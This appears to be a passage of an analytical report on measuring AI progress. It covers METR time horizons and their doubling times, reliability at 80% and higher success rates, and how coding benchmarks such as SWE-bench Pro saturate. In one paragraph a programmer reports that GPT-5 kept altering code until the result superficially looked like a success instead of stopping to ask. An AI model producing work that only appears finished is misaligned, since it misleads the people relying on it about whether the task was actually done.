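The enlarged set lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 models and raised those of newer ones, and both changes made the line steeper. The doubling time calculated from only the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 172 days on the original tasks and 151 days on the enlarged set. METR had added tasks as they passed its quality checks, without a fixed rule for what the whole set should contain. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, but still considered the enlarged set an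 improvement. The speed of progress measured this way is always specific to a particular mixture of tasks, and *My picture of the present in AI* argues that the horizon is becoming more sensitive to that mixture.

METR's change of testing software explains little of the difference, because it did not consistently make the line steeper or flatter. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, which would make the line steeper. But o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, which would make it flatter. On the enlarged set, three models had nearly the same horizons with either version of the software.

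Even within a single task set, the estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the start date. On the enlarged set, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for the March version. A line from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days. Starting from the November version gives 116 days, because it skips eight months in which the horizon barely grew. Anyone who picks a start date after looking at the chart can therefore make growth look faster or slower.

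The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs, also affects the comparison. From March 2023 to February 2025 the frontier went from 3.5 minutes to about an hour, crossing most of this stretch, so some of that 17-fold rise required little extra ability. Later models have been working above the stretch, where each doubling adds a similar amount of difficulty, and their horizons have kept growing at least as fast. The flat stretch therefore can't explain the rapid growth of 2025 and 2026. If anything, it makes the increase in speed look smaller than it was, because it exaggerates the progress of the GPT-4 years.

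Errors in the longest time horizons could exaggerate recent growth. Barry's correction for noisy human times, in the analysis for METR (2026), lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. Such a correction changes the doubling time less when growth is measured over a longer period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling every 3.2 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 30% lower, the doubling time becomes 3.7 months, and if it is 60% lower, 5 months. When growth is measured from the March 2023 GPT-4, the 30% correction only changes the doubling time from 4.5 months to 4.9.

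The starting point of that one-year comparison is also uncertain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, and on none of those that take two to four. METR's curve had to fit both results, and it reached 50% at 59 minutes. If the model had succeeded on one or two of the two-to-four-hour tasks, its horizon would have been longer and the growth since then slower.

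### Growth on other benchmarks

Other benchmarks can show whether the trend is peculiar to METR's tasks. The main obstacle for METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) was that most developers publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a and b in the formula for the success curve. METR therefore assumed that b, the drop in log-odds with each doubling of task length, was about 0.6, the average for its original tasks. It then calculated which horizon would produce the published score.

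Some benchmarks offered more detail. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, so METR could estimate both numbers. METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if b was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. When b is that low, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, and the time a task takes humans is too weak a predictor of its difficulty for a horizon to mean much. On the remaining benchmarks, METR found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly.

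*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated time horizons on a set of unusual machine learning problems, using models from June 2023 to February 2026. The horizon doubled about every five months, and a single curve fitted the whole period well. This supports fast growth since 2023 but gives little reason to think the pace kept increasing. The main weakness is that language models estimated how long the problems would take humans, and there were no real measurements to check those estimates against. The estimates were also for a typical AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR had let people use language models on its RE-Bench tasks. Such differences could shift all the horizons up or down, but probably have less effect on the doubling time.

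A different kind of measure gives one recent sign of a further speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR estimated Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, to be about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate can't be converted into a doubling time for the frontier horizon, because the index isn't measured in human time and the estimate covers only one company.

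The evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2024 than between 2019 and 2023 is good, because the difference appears on METR's original tasks. The horizon data provide much weaker evidence that growth sped up again in 2026.

### How much the agents may spend

A time horizon also depends on the token budget, which is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) an agent may read and write before a run ends. Longer tasks usually take more tokens because the agent has to read more files, run more commands and recover from more mistakes.

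If the budget is too small, an agent may fail a long task it would otherwise have finished. The error is largest for the best models, since weaker ones would have failed the longest tasks anyway. A budget that stays the same for years could therefore make growth look slower than it is. METR guards against this by checking that the limit did not cut runs short.

Raising the budget for newer models has the opposite effect. Suppose, for example, that an old model has a horizon of two hours on a small budget and three on a large one, while its successor has horizons of four and eight hours on the same budgets. Comparing the old model on the small budget with the new one on the large budget gives two doublings. Using the small budget for both gives one doubling, and using the large budget for both gives about 1.4. All three comparisons are correct, but only the last two keep the amount of text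 constant.

METR's approach works for finding out what a model can do when budget is not the obstacle, but it does not show how fast the horizon grows for a fixed amount of money. Measuring that would require running old and new models at several budgets and comparing them at equal cost, accounting for changes in token prices. A doubling time from a test with tight limits belongs on the same chart as METR's only if the limits did not affect the results.

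### The week-long tasks of November 2026

By early 2026, the shortage of long tasks had become the main obstacle to measuring growth. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks that determined the original horizons had taken its contractors eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2, a new generation of longer tasks, and found a doubling time of 3.6 months.

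Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that drew on coverage by The Information. A 40-hour week is more than three times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, but this ratio does not give a reliable growth rate because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

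The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal also reported. Timing a 40-hour task requires at least one skilled person to work on it for a week and succeed, and METR's earlier contractors often failed at much shorter tasks. Most of METR's earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the best available figure. If the estimates for the longest tasks were all four times too high, the horizons of the newest models would be too high by two doublings, or about seven months of growth. The errors would partly cancel out if some estimates were too high and others too low, but not if the estimators shared a tendency to overestimate long projects.

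Kinniment and colleagues also compared tasks that take humans equally long but differ in cost. Agents did worse on the costlier ones, so length alone does not determine how hard a task is for an AI. But the time horizon doubled at a similar rate for both groups, so their trends form roughly parallel lines on METR's chart, with the costlier tasks on the lower one. If the horizon on costlier tasks were always half as long, for example, it would reach any given length one doubling time (3.6 months) later. A company whose work resembles the costlier tasks would see the same progress after a delay.

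This result makes the growth rate more trustworthy than any one model's time horizon. It applies to tasks whose results a program can check and doesn't cover METR's new tests of judgment.

### Errors that move the horizons but not the growth rate

On November 29, nine days after METR's update, ErnestScribbler published the reanalysis of the human times that included failed attempts. It also treated each human time as uncertain, whereas METR treats it as exact, and included that uncertainty when calculating the horizons and the doubling time. The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. METR's contractors as a group may also be unusually fast or slow, which would matter more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

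Both can be true because the scale is logarithmic. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long. Since log₂(2.3) is 1.2, every point on the chart moves up by 1.2 doublings. The line moves up with them, but its slope stays the same, and so does T.

Such an error still matters for dates. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 1.2 doublings take a little over four months, so this error alone could shift the estimated date when AI first reached a horizon of one working day by about four months in either direction, even if the growth rate were estimated perfectly.

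An error changes the slope only if it affects short and long tasks differently. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raised but could not settle with the public data. Suppose the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones. The recorded times for the long tasks would then be half what the people who did the short tasks would have needed. Recent models' horizons depend on the long tasks, so they would be half their true length, while older models' horizons would be correct. True growth would be faster than METR's line suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

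## Success half the time and success nearly every time

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon fails about half of its two-hour tasks. Whether it is still worth using on them depends largely on how long it takes to find out which half. Suppose a person can either do a task in t hours or give it to an agent with success rate p, spend c hours checking the result, and redo the task if the result is wrong. The expected human time with the agent is

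c + (1 − p)t

which is less than t whenever c is less than pt. At a 50% success rate, a two-hour task is therefore worth delegating if checking takes less than an hour. If running some tests settles the matter in a minute, the agent saves almost half the person's time.

This calculation assumes that checking finds every failure. A change to payment software, for example, may pass its tests and still charge some customers twice, and reading the code closely enough to rule that out can take as long as writing it. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. For such work, the 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of the tasks people can hand over to AI.

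The way an agent fails matters too. In the discussion under tdko's post, a programmer compared how two models handled requests based on a mistaken assumption about the code. GPT-5 would keep changing things until the result superficially looked like a success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped and asked. The programmer preferred a model that stopped and asked, but suspected that doing so lowered its score on METR's tasks.

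### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

METR's curve, log-odds = a − b·log₂(t), also determines how much shorter tasks must be for a higher success rate. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln 4 = 1.386 at 80%. Call the two horizons t₅₀ and t₈₀. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

b·(log₂ t₅₀ − log₂ t₈₀) = 1.386

t₅₀ = 2^(1.386/b) × t₈₀

For GPT-5, with horizons of 137 and 25 minutes and a b of about 0.57, the gap is 2.45 doublings, or a factor of 5.5. If horizons double every four months and b stays the same, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does. The same calculation works for other success rates:

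| Success rate | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Task length for GPT-5 | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 137 min | 0 |
| 80% | 2.45 | 25 min | 10 months |
| 90% | 3.9 | 9 min | 16 months |
| 98% | 6.9 | 69 seconds | 28 months |
| 99% | 8.1 | 29 seconds | 33 months |

Only the first two rows use figures from METR. The others come from extending the curve to very short tasks, where it fits poorly, so they show how quickly the horizon shrinks but are not measurements.

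Both inputs are uncertain. METR listed GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original tasks as 138 minutes, which matches the 137-minute figure apart from rounding. The 25-minute figure comes from tdko, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon is longer on the enlarged task set, but that value can't be paired with the 25-minute figure, which comes from the original tasks.

Both GPT-5 figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting. As Alexander Barry explained in a note for METR that month, the fitting program had penalized steep curves. This made all the curves slightly too flat, so 80% horizons were generally too short. The true gap for GPT-5 is therefore probably a little smaller than 2.45 doublings.

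Later results are consistent with a delay of about ten months. At four months per doubling, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 should have grown to 71 minutes by February 2026. Barry's figures imply about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart that month. The close match is partly luck, because the two models attempted different task sets.

### Ten steps at 95% each

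Long tasks are hard partly because small risks of failure add up. If an agent completes each step of a ten-step task 95% of the time, and each step depends on the one before, it completes the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the whole task 98% of the time, it would need to complete each step 99.8% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

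By the same arithmetic, modest gains in reliability can produce large gains in task length. Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the 50% horizon. With a 5% failure rate, the chance of finishing drops to one half after about 13 steps, and with a 2.5% rate, it does so after about 27.

If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1. GPT-5's ratio is 5.5, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Barry also tried the kind of survival curve medical researchers use, with failure in place of death. This curve allows the risk to change as a task gets longer, and it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve.

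Tests can keep errors from compounding because they let the agent correct a mistake before building on it. Suppose a test catches every failed step and the agent gets one more try, also with a 5% chance of failure. Each step then fails only 0.25% of the time, and all ten succeed 97.5% of the time. But if the tests miss one failure in five, about 1% of steps contain an error the agent doesn't notice, and the final result is correct about 90% of the time, no matter how often the agent retries the failures it does notice.

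Retries also help less when a model fails the same tasks every time. Three independent attempts at a 50% success rate would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But in METR's tests on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, three attempts would solve about 63% of all the tasks, and no number of attempts would solve more than about two thirds. Somebody also has to recognize the successful attempt, so retries are most useful where there are good tests.

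### Why high reliability is hard to measure

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, and results at every task length affect both, so the 80% horizon doesn't measure reliability separately. A new model might match its predecessor on short tasks and do better only on very long ones. Its fitted curve would then be flatter, and its 80% horizon could be shorter even though the model was no less reliable on tasks of any length. Kwa described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

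Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten METR's curves, and they affect the 80% horizon especially strongly. If a curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a task, a failure counts against the curve's fit about ten times as much as it would if the prediction were 50%. When Barry removed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the shortest tasks, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Measuring a 99% horizon would take a much larger benchmark. Kwa estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR's enlarged set has in total. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score would only just be good evidence that the rate is above 99%. The tasks have to be diverse because a set of similar ones might leave out the kind of problem the model fails at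 in actual use.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% have broken tests or unfair instructions, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

### Are the published 80% horizons too long?

In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss fitted a model in which every task has its own difficulty. Average difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can be much easier or harder than average.

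An 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which the AI has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task picked at random. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, but half of one-hour tasks are 3 units of log-odds easier than that and half are 3 units harder. Its chance is about 99% on the easier tasks and 17% on the harder ones, so it solves only 58% of one-hour tasks. The average is below 80% because an easier task can raise the chance by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. At 50%, the gains and losses are equal, so the two horizons are the same.

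Moss calculated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a typical one of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure, which Moss took to be a typical horizon, was 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is more useful to someone who knows only how long a task takes.

In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR's method was closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard tasks at each length already lower it. Moss agreed that calling METR's figure typical had been wrong, but doubted that it was exactly marginal either.

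It was still unclear why Moss's own marginal horizons were so short. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times were guesses. If METR lists a four-hour task as taking one hour, it looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss had counted such errors as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician had treated guessed and measured times separately. Moss found this explanation plausible and thought estimates of 80% horizons depended heavily on their assumptions.

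Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis gives another reason to doubt the factor of ten. Their fuller model also averages over easy and hard tasks, but unlike Moss's, it lets the spread in difficulty change with task length. For the most capable AIs, its success curves nearly match those from a simpler version of METR's formula in which all AIs share the same b. If the hard tasks lowered 80% horizons tenfold, the two sets of curves would be far apart.

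Barry's note suggests that METR's 80% horizons are, if anything, too short. Fitting other reasonable curves raised them by up to 100%. Correcting for noise in the human times raised them by perhaps 20%, with a possible range of 0% to 50%. Noise lowers 80% horizons because some tasks take much longer than METR's figure, so a model's failures on them are counted as failures on short tasks. But excluding the public tasks lowered the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 70 minutes to about 51.

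The gap between the two horizons depends on these choices as well. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on the full task set are:

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve, no noise correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Usual curve, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Success capped at 99.5%, corrected | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
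| Same b for all models, corrected | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
| Survival curve, corrected | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |

Without the correction, Opus 4.6 appears to have a much wider gap than GPT-5, at 3.4 doublings, or more than 13 months. With it, every method gives 2.3 to 2.6 doublings, close to GPT-5's 2.45. The size of the correction is very uncertain, but the agreement makes a delay of nine or ten months more believable than the usual curve alone would.

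### Will higher reliability follow the same trend?

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, since a model's 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same fitted curve. If the curve's slope, b, is the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons is constant, so their trend lines must be parallel.

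Some independent evidence supports a shared b. When Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, the version with one b for all models did best of the methods tried. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this version predicted better than METR's usual curve on almost every measure. These results support parallel trends at the success rates METR can measure, but they provide little evidence about 99% success, where a few failures unrelated to task length could outweigh the effect of length.

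Barry's 99.5% cap allowed for such failures. Barry based it on human reliability research, which shows that people fail at even trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If an AI had a similar cap at 98%, its 99% horizon would stay at zero however fast its 50% horizon grew.

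## Telling when a benchmark no longer separates the best models

People call a benchmark saturated in three situations. The best score may be close to 100%, like the 97.0% that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. The best models may do as well as people. Or the best models' scores may be so close that chance could explain the differences. These situations often coincide, but only the third stops a benchmark from ranking the best models.

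Human performance is a poor guide to whether a benchmark still works. METR's contractors succeeded in only about half of their attempts at its longer tasks, so a model could beat them with a score of 60%, and better models could still score much higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language model benchmarks, leaves human performance out of its definition of saturation for this reason, and because human scores are often missing or inconsistent. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that models seem able to reach. If the top models are indistinguishable at a much lower level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still score higher.

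Models can tie far below a benchmark's maximum score. In July 2026, the data company Snorkel AI reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored exactly 34.7% on its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI, 2026). The company checked the results because the tie looked suspicious, and concluded that it was a coincidence. The score therefore gave no reason to choose one of the three models over the others.

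### How large a gap a 500-task test can detect

Suppose a model solves 400 tasks on a 500-task benchmark, a score of 80%. Those 500 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks the designers could have chosen, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a pass rate s on n tasks, it is

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

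which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both. If both score around 80% on a 500-task benchmark, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, √2 times that of either score alone. The gap has to reach about 5 points, or 25 tasks, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a one-point gap with the same confidence would take about 12,300 tasks, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

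This rule is somewhat too strict, because both models attempt the same tasks and an easy sample raises both scores. Only the tasks on which they get different results matter. If there are 60 of these, the standard error of the difference is about √60/500, or 1.5 points, and a gap of 3 points is enough. But this calculation requires each model's result on every task, which a leaderboard of overall scores doesn't provide.

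The top scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, were once within half a percentage point of each other. The website There's An AI For That lists the scores that developers reported: 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The highest and lowest of these differ by only one and a half tasks, which is within the noise, so the scores can't be used to rank the three models.

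Two months later, Claude Opus 4.7 ended the plateau by scoring 87.6%. That is 6.7 points above the previous best, or almost three standard errors of the difference, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But part of it may come from answers memorized during training.

As scores approach 100%, the standard error gets smaller, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. On 500 tasks, the standard error at 97% is 0.8 points, and a new model would have to score about 98.8% to be reliably better than one at 97%. That means eliminating three fifths of the remaining failures, while reliably beating a model at 80% takes eliminating just under a quarter of its failures. If 2% of the tasks are faulty, even a perfect programmer could not show a reliable lead over the model at 97%.

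### An index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues turned this reasoning into a number between 0 and 1. They took the scores of the five best models on each benchmark and divided the gap between the first and the fifth, s₁ − s₅, by an estimate of its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

If the five models have nearly equal scores, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. The index falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The estimated standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

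The formula divides by √n, where n is the number of test items, while the ordinary one divides by n. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand, and with the ordinary formula the very large ones would almost never have counted as saturated. But dividing by √n makes the standard errors much too large. For a model scoring 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error becomes 8.5 points instead of 1.8.

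By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. But the count depends heavily on √n. LiveCodeBench, the collection of programming contest problems, got an index of 0.77 because its first and fifth models were 3.9 points apart on 1,000 problems. By the ordinary formula, that gap is 2.9 standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although most of the others moved only to a neighboring one. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one no longer separates the best models.

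The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%.

Akhtar and colleagues then checked which properties of a benchmark went with a high index:

| Property | Comparison | Result |
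|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 2 years old against over 5 | 42.9% saturated against 54.5% |
| Size | Number of test items | Larger tests were less saturated |
| Authorship | Experts against crowdworkers | Expert-written tests were less saturated at similar ages |
| Secrecy | 4 private tests against 56 public | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed choices against 31 with free answers | No clear difference |
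| Templates | 14 built from templates against 46 not | No clear difference |
| Language | 44 in English only against 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Popularity | Citations | No clear link after allowing for age |

A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent effects when one statistical model included all the properties. However, the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, and the effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger benchmark has a smaller estimated error.

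The finding that hiding tasks doesn't help matters most to people who design coding tests, since many of them hide their tasks to keep the answers out of training data. Four private benchmarks are too few to show this, but it is plausible because secrecy only prevents models from being trained on the answers. A model that has improved at programming will still score higher on a hidden test.

### Why steady progress uses up a test quickly

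A benchmark is useful for only a limited time, even without leaks or badly written tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so the benchmark can't show which is better. The same happens at 100%. The paper's statistical model gives each AI a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. As capability rises, the score follows an S-curve. It stays near the bottom while models are much too weak for the test, rises quickly when capability and difficulty are about equal, and levels off once models are much too strong. Ho and colleagues point out that AI models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle, where the score is informative.

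We can use log-odds to estimate how long a benchmark will keep separating the best models. If the pass rate, s, follows a logistic curve, steady growth in capability adds the same amount, g, to its log-odds every month. The pass rate itself rises by about g·s(1 − s) a month, which is largest when s is 50% and tiny when it is near 0% or 100%.

OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The log-odds rose from ln(0.233/0.767) = −1.19 to ln(0.803/0.197) = 1.41, a gain of 2.6, or 0.32 a month. A rise from 10% to 90% is a gain of 2 × ln 9 = 4.39, which takes between 13 and 14 months at that rate.

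A benchmark score that started at 10% and improved at this rate would reach 23%, 44%, 67%, 85%, 94% and 97% at successive three-month intervals. Someone who watched only the pass rate would see progress speed up in the first half-year and slow down sharply after the first year, even though the underlying growth stayed the same.

The starting score matters a lot. At the same rate, a test that starts at 80% reaches 90% in two and a half months. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call such a test "already dead" and recommend that a new benchmark start between 0.1% and 10% for frontier models. Starting at 0.1% instead of 10% would add more than 14 months to the time taken to reach 90%, but researchers would learn little from the test for most of those extra months. On a 500-task benchmark, a model scoring 0.1% solves an average of one task every two full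 runs.

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they come from two scores on one benchmark and assume that log-odds are a fair scale for capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small step in score may reflect a huge gain in capability or almost none. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks is an example. This objection applies less to an estimate of a benchmark's useful life in months than to a claim about the speed of progress, because the estimate only concerns how the score will change. The estimate still assumes that future scores will rise in log-odds about as they have so far.

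### Why SWE-bench Pro rose faster than METR's curve implies

METR's results give a second estimate. With a slope b of about 0.57 per doubling of task length and a doubling time of four months, the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise by 0.14 a month. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% success would take about 31 months, more than twice as long as on SWE-bench Pro. With METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, it would still take 28 months.

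The earlier scores on the SWE-bench family allow the same calculation:

| Scores | Gain in log-odds | Months | Gain per month | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 1.96% to 20% | 2.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 33.2% to 96.0% | 3.9 | 23 | 0.17 | 26 |
| SWE-bench Pro, best reported, 23.3% to 80.3% | 2.6 | 8 | 0.32 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Pro, standardized, 23.3% to 59.1% | 1.6 | about 8 | 0.19 | 23 |
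| METR's curve, tasks of one length | 0.57 per doubling | 4 per doubling | 0.14 | 31 |

The two rows for SWE-bench Pro differ because they used different scaffolds and models. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, ran the first models in a scaffold called SWE-Agent. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%, when most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses standardized scaffolds, the best score on June 9, 2026 was 59.1%, by GPT-5.4.

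If the standardized scores also took about eight months to rise, their pace was 0.19 a month. That removes roughly half the difference between 14 months and METR's 31. But this pace probably understates progress, because the leaderboard omits some strong models. In October, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* found no entry on it for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The best standardized score was then 61.5%, while the highest score from any source was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

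The rise wasn't steady either. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 52% by November 24, 2025, and GPT-5.2 55.6% by December 11, according to AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*. About half of the eight-month gain in log-odds therefore came in roughly the first two months, when developers also began reporting their own results. A new scaffold can raise a score immediately, but it doesn't produce the same gain every month.

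A benchmark's scores could also rise quickly because its tasks are similar. If all the tasks were equally hard, models would quickly go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. METR's tasks are more varied, which flattens the curve. To match SWE-bench Pro's pace with a four-month doubling time, b would have to be 1.3, more than twice GPT-5's value. However, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also much alike, since they all come from 12 Python projects. Its scores rose by only 0.17 a month, so similarity is unlikely to be the main reason for SWE-bench Pro's pace.

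Developers may also train their models for this kind of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Automatic checking alone doesn't explain the difference, because a program also scores METR's tasks. Training would explain it only if developers trained models on the particular format of SWE-bench. Nobody has published a measurement of how much such training adds to the score.

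It is easier to put a limit on how much leaked answers raise scores. Scale AI keeps a private set of tasks taken from commercial code, which models are much less likely to have seen. In October, Muse Spark 1.1 led both standardized leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, according to Morph. That is a gap of 0.4 in log-odds. Even if the gap came entirely from leaks, and not from harder private tasks, it would be less than a sixth of SWE-bench Pro's total rise. This limit applies only to Muse Spark 1.1, because other models may have memorized more.

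Tests that accept incomplete solutions can't have contributed much to the gain either. In OpenAI's review, engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the figure was 4.1% in an AI-assisted review. Even in the most extreme case, where lax tests added 9.4 points to the final score and nothing to the first, the gain would be 2.1 units of log-odds, and going from 10% to 90% would take 17 months instead of 14.

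Of these explanations, the change of scaffold has the most evidence, although the comparison also involves different models. Training for the format may matter as much, but the size of its effect is unknown. At rates of 0.14 to 0.32 a month, a coding benchmark that starts at 23% would reach 90% in 10 to 24 months. SWE-bench Pro came within a fraction of a point of 90% in about a year.

### The 16-hour limit of METR's earlier tasks

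A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, but the tasks used to estimate it have a maximum length. None of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set takes a person more than 30 hours. If a model had a 16-hour horizon and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would still solve 37% of 30-hour tasks. A model with a 30-hour horizon would solve at least half the tasks at every length in the set, so METR would have to extend the curve past the data to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%.

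Long before that, the set stops separating models. Two models with the same slope and horizons of 20 and 40 hours would solve about 68% and 79% of eight-hour tasks. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and with that many tasks the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 11 points, roughly as large as the difference itself. Results on the long tasks could therefore easily fail to show a full doubling of the horizon, or four months of progress.

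METR's published intervals widened accordingly. On the January set, the top of the 95% interval was 4.1 times the bottom for GPT-5 and 4.3 times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 12 times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the GPT-5 interval covers about eight months of progress and the Opus 4.6 interval covers more than fourteen.

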